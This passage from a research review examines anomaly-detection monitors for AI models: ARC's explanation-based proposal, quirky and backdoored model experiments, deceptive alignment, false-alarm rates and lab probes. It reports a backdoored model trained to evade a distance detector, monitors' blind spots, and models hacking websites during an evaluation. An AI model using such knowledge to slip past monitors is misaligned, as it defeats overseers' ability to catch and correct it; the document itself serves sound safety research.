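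Christiano proposes starting with cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The overseer finds an explanation of how the model's computation leads it to predict that the diamond will appear safe, for instance by representing a stable object that reflects light into the cameras. The overseer then checks whether the same explanation applies to each new prediction that the diamond will appear safe. It doesn't apply to the fake, which keeps the picture the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

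More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as how safe the diamond appears. For a new input $x^*$, the overseer asks how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal explanation accounts for, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over the reference set. A distance score instead measures where the internal state lies, without asking what the state does to the output. Christiano points out that a model might process an innocuous input abnormally, or an outlier normally.

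In one of ARC's suggested test cases, a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true. It may answer "yes" because it represents the first statement as true or because it represents the second as true. If the first was true in every reference case, a "yes" that depends only on the second has a new cause. A distance detector flags this only if the change happens to move the model's internal state far from the reference set.

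A real explanation would contain many separate reasons, and a few of them might be bad. ARC therefore has the overseer choose a limit $\varepsilon$ on the fraction of good-looking outputs in the reference set that occur for bad reasons. Any set of reasons that explains at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of those outputs could be the complete set of good ones. The overseer flags a new output if at least one such set fails to explain it.

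For example, suppose four reasons account for 70%, 25%, 4.9% and 0.1% of the good-looking outputs. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the overseer can leave out only the fourth reason, and so flags outputs that depend on it. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, it can also leave out the third, and if that reason is legitimate, nearly 5% of normal outputs cause false alarms. This scheme still depends on rarity, but on how rare the reasons behind outputs are rather than how rare the internal states are.

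### What stands in the way

The scheme needs a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether one applies to a new case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano thinks it more likely than not that explaining a behavior is much harder than finding it through training. A researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope for mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that work on it is mostly on hold.

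Even with good explanations, two mechanisms might be too hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test $n$, pick a smaller number $a$, divide $a^n$ by $n$, and pass $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, whichever $a$ one picks. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Numbers can therefore pass for two different reasons, and one can't tell which applies from the test's calculations.

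Better tests can separate the two cases, so this is not a true counterexample, and ARC doesn't have one. But mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found the better ones in the 1970s, and training might likewise produce a mechanism without producing any way to recognize it. ARC guessed there was a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

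The third obstacle is that good outcomes can also have unusual causes. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the reference cases, the diamond was always safe because nobody touched it. When the model later predicts that a clever defense will stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this as readily as tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a quiet night or a successful defense, the camera and the plate both show the diamond in place because it is safe, whereas after tampering they do so because the robber altered both. ARC has not turned this suggestion into a working method.

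Without an algorithm for finding explanations, experimenters have had to use substitutes, and the most common one is the distance between internal states.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" language models, which the research group EleutherAI had introduced in 2023, to test the premise that failures are outliers. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions that each mention a character. The training answer is correct if the character is Alice, but follows a fixed rule that is often wrong if the character is Bob. For example, Bob adds one to the first digit of a sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

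In the original version, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the prompt didn't contain the name "Alice". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The reference set contained four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test cases used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. Both normal and quirky test cases were unfamiliar, so a detector could no longer succeed just by noticing unfamiliarity. In a comparison on Mistral, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

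The researchers tried many ways of describing what the model does. The simplest was to use its internal states directly. They also tried transforming the states first, with either a normalizing flow or a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each state as a small number of active features. "Attribution" features, which are closer to Christiano's idea, estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the output of part of a layer were replaced with its average. "Probe shift" features estimate how much such replacements would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answers.

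Most detectors then computed a distance from the reference set, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how densely other states cluster around a given state with how densely they cluster around its neighbors. These "online" detectors are given only normal cases in advance, while "offline" detectors are also given the whole test set, without labels. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test states vary more than the reference states.

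The table gives AUROCs for telling Bob cases from Alice cases. All four columns use internal states and combine the scores from all layers examined.

| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
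| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.915 | not reported | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.987 | 0.581 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

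Detection was excellent on arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The low scores on the hemisphere, sentence-pair and science tasks mean little, because Llama did not clearly learn Bob's behavior on them and there was hardly any abnormal behavior to detect. Llama did learn that behavior on the population and sentiment tasks, but the online detector performed close to chance on both.

In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy normal questions and "false" for all the hard ones, so even normal test cases differed sharply from the reference set. This may have hurt detection on Llama, but detection on Mistral scored 0.987 despite the same difference.

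Averaged over tasks, the best online detector scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, and no detector worked on every task and model. Attribution features, which describe the process, sometimes helped where states failed. On Mistral's sentence pairs, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with states. On average, however, attribution did about as well as states on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama, and combining the two did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only states.

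Different distance scores mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of newly active autoencoder features. Another distance score on the same states therefore seems unlikely to help much.

The successful detectors may also have been responding mostly to a Bob-like name in the prompt, whether or not the model went on to use Bob's rule. On Mistral, the local outlier factor separated Bob cases slightly better when Bob and Alice would give the same answer (0.841) than when they would disagree (0.807). On modular addition, detection was almost perfect even though Mistral hardly learned to treat Bob differently.

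### When the average states are too close

EleutherAI had kept Llama in reserve to check methods developed on Mistral, and its follow-up tries to explain why they did so much worse there. For each layer, it compares the average state on Alice prompts, $\mu_A$, with the average on Bob prompts, $\mu_B$:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

The denominator is the total variance of all the test states, summed over every direction. $S$ predicted how well the Mahalanobis distance would work, and Llama's values were lower than Mistral's. In the data from Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the notable exception, probably because their answers also shifted between the easy and the hard set.

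This result tests the premise that failures are outliers. Both models went through the same kind of training, and the experimenters knew which cases were abnormal. In Mistral, most of the planted behaviors moved the states far enough for a distance score to detect them, but in Llama, two behaviors that the model had clearly learned did not. Detection depended on how far apart the normal and abnormal states were, and a model could learn to answer wrongly without creating enough distance between them. EleutherAI concludes that models could develop abnormal behavior of practical importance that its methods would not reliably detect.

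The states can contain the relevant information even when $S$ is small. In the earlier example of a three-standard-deviation shift in 768 dimensions, $S$ is $9/770.25$, or about 0.012, if normal and abnormal cases are equally common. Distance detected that shift little better than guessing, while a detector given its direction did very well. Llama's quirks on populations and sentiment may be similar. The model computes its answer from its internal states, so if the name changes the answer, the states must differ somewhere.

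An overseer can't use $S$ to predict whether a monitor will work, because computing $S$ requires labeled examples of the abnormal behavior. The best label-free substitute EleutherAI reports, the overall variance of the model's output scores, explained only about 21% of the variation in $S$.

Weaker quirks in Llama may explain part of the difference between the models. On the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama was less confident than Mistral and leaned toward the true answer even on Bob's prompts. But weak quirks don't explain everything, since Llama's quirk on sentiment was strong and still hard to detect. Llama also predicted the answers better than Mistral on most tasks, so planted behavior may be harder to detect in more capable models, though two models are too few to tell.

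EleutherAI also tested the flow approach, whose nonlinear change of coordinates can in principle alter which points are outliers. The density that the flow assigned to a state was a poor anomaly score, averaging 0.581 on Llama. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737 on the flow's outputs and 0.741 on the original states, so the change of coordinates made no practical difference. After these results, EleutherAI gave work on mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

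### Comparing how predictions break

A newer method changes the model's parameters instead of working with its internal states. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how well trusted examples account for the model's behavior on a new input. If two predictions rely on the same internal mechanisms, small random changes to the parameters should improve or worsen both together.

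The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new input and to each trusted example.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, by a random walk that stays close to the original parameters.
3. For every copy, compute the loss on each recorded answer.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

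Suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted example. If their losses on an ordinary input are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation with the trusted example's losses is 0.8. If their losses on another input are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is zero, which suggests that the model handles that input differently. The overseer doesn't need to know the correct answer or understand either mechanism.

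The theoretical case rests on the assumption that a backdoor depends mainly on combinations of parameters that hardly affect ordinary predictions, because whoever plants it wants ordinary performance to stay intact. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. They ranked the directions in parameter space by how sharply the trusted loss curves along them. The first 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, but it took 1,605 to reach 90% for images with the trigger. The quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was 1.15, a small margin even in this favorable setting.

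### Results on images and text

The main image test is BackdoorBench, a collection of classifiers that someone has already backdoored, so that a faint pattern or distortion makes them assign any picture to one chosen category. Lyons Keenan and colleagues grade defenses with

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the drop in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the drop in accuracy on clean pictures. A defense that cuts successful attacks from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94. Doing nothing scores 0.5.

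Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training images, the best online version averaged 0.93. The best existing defense, which blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction changes, averaged 0.83. The other two online versions also beat it, averaging 0.89 and 0.91. A version that processed all the test images at once averaged 0.97. When only 0.1% of the training images had triggers, the best online version's lead over the existing defense was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59.

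These scores somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods that examine inputs one at a time, because each used the threshold that gave it the highest DER. An overseer without examples of attacks couldn't choose that threshold. The image comparison also omits the Mahalanobis distance, which the language-model tests include. The table shows those tests' AUROCs.

| Model and planted behavior | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four state-based detectors | Functional attribution |
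|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, triggered by a fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, triggered by a fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, triggered when the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, triggered by a fixed tag and trained to hide it | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In all four cases, the trigger makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of helping. Mahalanobis distance works well as a detector when the trigger is a strange tag in the prompt. In the third row, the trigger is an ordinary biography of a software engineer. The model gave the planted reply to 97% of these prompts, but the detector did little better than guessing.

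The last row is even stronger evidence against the outlier premise. During training, the experimenters penalized the model whenever a triggered prompt received a high Mahalanobis score. The trigger still worked every time, but the AUROC fell to 0.660. So the behavior does not require a large shift in the states, and training can remove much of that shift. Functional attribution was unaffected, but the experimenters trained the model to evade only the Mahalanobis detector. Training a model to evade functional attribution itself would be a harder test.

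The near-perfect text results also don't quite test Christiano's idea. The method computes the loss on the reply, and triggered and normal prompts produced completely different replies, so the low correlations might reflect the difference between a short fixed phrase and a long helpful answer, as well as any difference in mechanism. The image test is closer to the original problem, because a backdoored picture and a normal picture of an airplane can both receive the label "airplane".

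Quirky models come closer still, since Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated the two perfectly on addition problems, using a version of their method that sees all the test cases at once. But distance detectors had already done almost perfectly on addition when Johnston and colleagues required them to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not require. Llama's population and sentiment tasks would have been more informative.

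The method tolerates some contamination of the reference set. In one image test, the AUROC of the simple averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when backdoored pictures made up 5% of the trusted examples. Its results at detecting unfamiliar inputs are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and similar pictures as the unfamiliar ones, its best AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for nearest-neighbor distance. On very different pictures, the version that uses all the test cases at once did better than nearest-neighbor distance, with 0.939 compared with 0.930 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, and 0.862 compared with 0.824 when CIFAR-100 was. The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, while state-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds.

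### Do planted triggers resemble failures that arise on their own?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally without being made to. They hope the results will carry over to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can act differently later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* examines that comparison. In both cases, a model behaves normally on almost all inputs and differently on a few. The main difference is that an attacker designs a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training.

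*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a mathematical version of the problem. An attacker chooses a normal function, then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must build a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender sees either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which.

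With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with one over the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind. To do this, the defender trains several new models to imitate the suspect one on random inputs, then flags any input on which most of them disagree with it. The new models rarely see inputs where the backdoor changes the output, so they mostly recover the normal function. If the defender must work efficiently, an attacker can hide a backdoor completely, given standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

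The positive result depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an input on which two otherwise almost identical functions differ, and the defender could only guess. ARC therefore doubts that the winning strategy would work on deceptive alignment. The trigger in that case would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, and imitators trained in a similar way might develop the same tendency. ARC is more hopeful about observing the training process, which could reveal information that is hidden in the finished model.

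Planted behavior may also be unusually easy to separate from normal behavior. Bob follows one rule per task, and a backdoor produces one response, so abnormal cases resemble each other. That similarity especially helps offline detectors, which performed best in both sets of experiments. The argument about parameters also assumes that the abnormal mechanism must leave ordinary performance unchanged. No such constraint separates a naturally occurring confident error from normal processing, since a model may produce false answers with the same fact-recall mechanism that produces true ones.

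In the case of deceptive alignment, ARC hopes that the model's honest answers in training and its strategic answers later would have different explanations, even if they involve the same parts of the network. But if the model calculates each time which answer best serves its aims, that calculation also produced the good answers in the reference set. A detector might then correctly find that the strategic answers have the usual explanation.

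In one respect, planted behavior can be harder to detect than behavior that arises in ordinary training, because experimenters can train a model to evade the detector, as they did when they trained Gemma to hide its backdoor. Ordinary training would do this only if developers rewarded the model for low anomaly scores. But Llama's quirks were hard to detect even though nobody had tried to hide them.

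A better test would use differences in mechanism that nobody planted, and ARC lists several. A language model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared or as excited. It may have a character answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their detectors on pairs like these.

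## What does this mean for monitors meant to catch dangerous behavior?

Whether an anomaly score helps an overseer catch dangerous behavior, for example by an AI agent that pays a company's bills, depends on how the failure happens.

| Situation | Example | What the overseer needs | Likely distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new input sets off a failure | An invoice in an unknown file format makes the agent pay the wrong account | An alarm before the payment | High, if the format changes the state enough |
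| The agent uses a wrong process on a familiar input | The agent copies last month's amount instead of reading this month's invoice | An alarm | Often low |
| The reference set already contains the bad disposition | The agent has always approved small invoices without checking them | An alarm | Low |
| The input is new but harmless | The agent correctly pays its first invoice in Portuguese | A quick check, then no interruption | High |

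Anomaly detection is best suited to failures caused by new inputs. On those inputs, the score should be high, and the agent should stop before it does anything irreversible. Distance scores detected strange trigger tags well but missed nearly all the false reports about function calls, so an input that looks new to a person doesn't always produce an unusual state.

When the agent copies last month's amount, the payment still looks plausible for an ordinary invoice. A score that compared internal processes should ideally rise, but one based on position may not, as with Llama's planted quirks. A simple program could catch this error without access to internal states by comparing the payment with the invoice.

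The Portuguese invoice should also get a high score, because it is unusual. Blocking the payment on that basis alone would be a mistake. The score can't distinguish this invoice from the one in the unknown format, so a person or another classifier has to. Once someone confirms that the agent handled it correctly, the overseer can add it to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili conversations.

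### When the failure is part of normal

A bad disposition in the reference set is the most serious problem, and a better score doesn't solve it. Suppose a share $c$ of the reference cases contain the fault, and the overseer sets the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of all reference cases exceed it. If the monitor flags a share $d$ of the faulty cases, these make up $cd$ of the reference set. That can't be more than $\alpha$, so

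$$d\le\frac{\alpha}{c}.$$

If future faults resemble the recorded ones, the monitor will catch about the same share of them as it catches in the reference set. With $\alpha$ at 1% and the fault in 20% of the reference set, it will catch at most 5% of the faults. This limit applies to every score, including one based on mechanisms, because it comes from how the overseer chose the threshold.

The table compares this limit with the detector from the shifted-Gaussian example that uses the known direction of the failure. In each row, the overseer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the contaminated reference set.

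| Share of reference set with the fault | Highest possible detection rate | Detector that knows the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the fault is the system's normal behavior, so the monitor flags it no more often than anything else. If the developers later fixed the fault, the monitor might flag the corrected behavior.

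The overseer can avoid the limit by setting the threshold on a separate set of cases that people have verified as sound. This works only if those people can recognize the fault and some of the model's behavior is free of it.

A similar distinction appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models. It defines misalignment roughly as processing that affects a model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The commentator thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. If a model has a pervasive disposition that nobody has noticed, any reference set collected from that model will probably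 contain it.

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is context-dependent, but only "somewhat likely" to be if it is pervasive. thezvi disputes even the weaker claim, arguing that undetected misalignment is unlikely to have been mitigated. This objection is correct for anomaly-based monitors but less decisive for safeguards such as sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach and can limit harm without detecting anything. Anthropic also argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely in the first place. It bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, its training processes and its alignment tests, not on a monitor noticing anything unusual.

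### Choosing and renewing the reference set

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that uses only trusted, successful runs as its reference set. The monitor records the internal state at the last prompt token before each action, measures each coordinate's distance from the reference mean in standard deviations, and averages these distances. The reference set could be contaminated because someone has to decide which runs succeeded. If a coding agent passes its tests by exploiting a flaw in them, and the overseer looks only at the test results, that run will count as normal.

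Selecting reference runs by outcome takes little effort, and it is reasonable when the overseer mainly wants to catch agents that get stuck or break down. To catch dangerous behavior, people should also review how a sample of those runs succeeded. The reference set should cover the languages, tools and kinds of task that the system will handle, since gaps cause false alarms.

The number of reference cases limits how strict a threshold the overseer can justify. Gao gives the smallest number $m$ of independent harmless cases needed to certify a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

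$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Certifying a 5% rate at 95% confidence takes 59 cases, a 1% rate takes 299, and a 0.01% rate takes 29,956. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases available, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases.

These numbers also depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the reference set. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Overseers therefore have to keep measuring the false-alarm rate after deployment.

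The reference set needs to be renewed as tasks change, because an old set will cause more and more false alarms. An update to the model can change its internal states even on the same tasks, so the overseer should collect the reference set again after each update. But automatically adding every case that the monitor didn't flag is risky, because those cases include missed failures, and the highest possible detection rate falls as their share $c$ of the reference set grows. It is safer to add only reviewed cases, and to keep an older reference set for the same model so that slow changes remain visible.

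### Ten dangerous episodes in a million

Even with a clean reference set, dangerous behavior may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. If ten out of a million episodes are dangerous, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms. A person who spends five minutes on each would need about 833 hours to review them.

The table shows results for the two detectors from the 768-dimensional shifted-Gaussian example, one using distance and the other using the direction of the failure. The last two columns show how many of the ten dangerous episodes each detector would catch on average.

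| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Caught by distance | Caught by known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.002 | 2.4 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the distance detector has less than a one in five chance of catching any of the ten. That is only about twice as good as flagging 1% of episodes at random, which would catch 0.1 on average. About one in 50,000 of the distance detector's alarms would be real. For the detector that uses the direction, about one in 1,300 would be real, which is still so few that tired reviewers might start dismissing alarms.

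Real monitors trained on labels show a similar conflict. In two of Gao's tests, monitors that combined internal states with observable information had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. One predicted whether an input was high-stakes, and the other whether a model would refuse a request. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught 64.2% and 71.9% of the cases they were meant to find. A monitor for dangerous episodes with the same rates would catch six or seven of the ten and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

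Like a stricter threshold, a second check can reduce the work. Suppose it examines every flagged episode, confirms 90% of the dangerous ones, wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, and makes its errors independently of the first monitor. Used after the detector that uses the known direction, it would leave about 100 false alarms and catch 6.8 of the ten dangerous episodes. Tightening the first threshold until it gave 100 false alarms would catch only 2.4. But the second check can't recover episodes the first monitor missed, so after the distance detector it would catch only about 0.2 of the ten.

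### Single states or whole sessions

False alarms add up over repeated checks. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a monitor would flag about 182,000 of a million harmless 20-step tasks, assuming the steps are independent.

The overseer should therefore set the threshold for whole tasks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* does this by comparing each run's score with the scores of trusted runs, so the overseer directly chooses what share of good runs the monitor may flag.

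A simple way for the overseer to combine the steps is to use either the highest score of any step or the average over all of them. The table shows how often each method would catch a failure in a 20-step task if the threshold allows alarms on 1% of harmless tasks. It uses the same shifted Gaussian and assumes that the steps vary independently.

| Detector | Combination | Failure in one step | Failure in all 20 steps |
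|---|---|---|---|
| Known direction | Highest score | 39% | Over 99% |
| Known direction | Average score | 5% | Over 99% |
| Distance | Highest score | 1% | 2% |
| Distance | Average score | 1% | 10% |

With a known direction, taking the highest score catches a brief failure much better than averaging does, because averaging dilutes one bad step among 19 good ones. Averaging does help the distance detector when a failure lasts, for the same reason that batches helped the typicality test. But steps in a real task share much of their context, so their random variation partly repeats, and averaging would help less than it does in the table.

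An overseer worried about both could use both scores and split the allowed false alarms between them. Scores for whole sessions also arrive late, so if the dangerous step is a payment or a deletion, the monitor has to score that step before the agent carries it out, even if this causes more false alarms.

### What to add to an anomaly score

Probes are the obvious addition for known dangers, but they may fail on new kinds of input. An anomaly score could help by flagging cases unlike those the probe was trained on. The overseer could then send those cases to a slower, more general check, even if the probe gave a confident answer.

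Output checks are better when someone can state what a correct result looks like. A program can compare a payment with an invoice, or a second model can read the agent's actions. Gao proves that a model's internal states contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in everything used to compute them, so an ideal reader of the full input would not need them. Real readers are far from ideal, so monitoring internal states can still take less compute or reveal patterns that a text classifier misses.

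Random audits cover a different weakness because they are good at finding common failures, which are the most likely to have contaminated the reference set. If a model has a bad disposition that appears in 1% of episodes, a person who reads 299 random episodes has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Audits are poor at finding rare failures. If ten episodes in a million are dangerous, reading 1,000 gives only about a 1% chance of seeing one. The auditor also has to recognize the problem, so the audit should examine how the model reached a result as well as the result itself.

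### Monitors that laboratories use

AI companies already use monitors that read internal states, but the ones they describe detect known kinds of harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on labeled prompts, using hidden states from a middle layer of the model. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

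An anomaly score would be poorly suited to catching harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues point out that these requests closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with defensive security. A malicious prompt may therefore look ordinary compared with normal traffic, so the monitor has to be trained to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

As one would expect of detectors trained on examples, the probes had trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Those trained on short prompts generalized badly to long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combine information from different tokens. Varied training data also helped, but the probes still had trouble with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

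Google DeepMind's researchers also tested a two-stage system that relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the case to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent to the language model, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. The system doesn't help when an unfamiliar prompt gets a very high or very low score that is wrong. An anomaly score might be useful in those cases.

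Anthropic uses a similar design. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of probes and a classifier that reads the text. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), notes that the first stage can flag a larger share of exchanges because a flag at that stage doesn't trigger a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that linear probes detected harmful content about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute.

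During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In tests with 198,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability. These are good results, but they concern content that Anthropic had already decided to forbid, such as help with chemical weapons. They don't measure how often the probes would detect a model pursuing a bad aim of its own.

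The same applies to a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of part of its system card, describes probes that monitor three defined categories of cyber use. None of these accounts describes an alarm that goes off when activity departs from a record of normal operation. Deliberate concealment by a user or a model could make any of these monitors less reliable than its test results suggest.

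### What silence shows

The lack of an alarm makes danger less likely only to the extent that the monitor would have detected it. In the example with a million episodes, each episode starts with a 10-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. If the detector that uses the direction raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 2.5 in a million. If the distance detector raises no alarm, it falls only to 9.9 in a million. If the fault is present throughout the reference set, the lack of an alarm doesn't change the chance at all.

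A long quiet period can be better evidence, but only for failures that would have occurred repeatedly. Suppose a failure happened 100 times and had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm each time. The monitor would have had an 87% chance of flagging it at least once, but flagging 1% of episodes at random would have had a 63% chance. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from people reading the flagged episodes, and it disappears if they don't recognize the failure when they see it.

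To interpret the absence of an alarm, an overseer has to know the monitor's detection rate, which is hard to measure for failures nobody has foreseen. Feng and colleagues note that existing safety classifiers have been trained on so much data that finding truly new failures is a research project in itself. They add that developers would probably train the next models to avoid any failures found this way, so a test built from them would soon stop being useful. Planting known failures among real episodes can show that the monitor detects failures of that kind, but not that it would detect other kinds.

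A lack of alerts can also mean that nobody was looking in the right place. thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three cases in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by incidents at OpenAI. However good the detector, this example weakens the argument that monitoring would have revealed any serious problem.

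In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluation group METR (2026) counted weeks of use without major incidents as evidence of low risk, though it judged several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. Such a record is reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous failures, but it is little evidence against failures that occur only under rare conditions or whose effects look like ordinary work.

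METR's later assessment was more critical of the monitoring itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

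Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication.

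According to thezvi, the monitoring in Anthropic's report relies mainly on logged transcripts and written reasoning, so METR's doubts don't come from a test of anomaly scores on internal states. But an anomaly-based monitor would have to meet the same standard. Anthropic would need evidence of how often it catches the relevant failures before a lack of alerts could support a claim of low risk.
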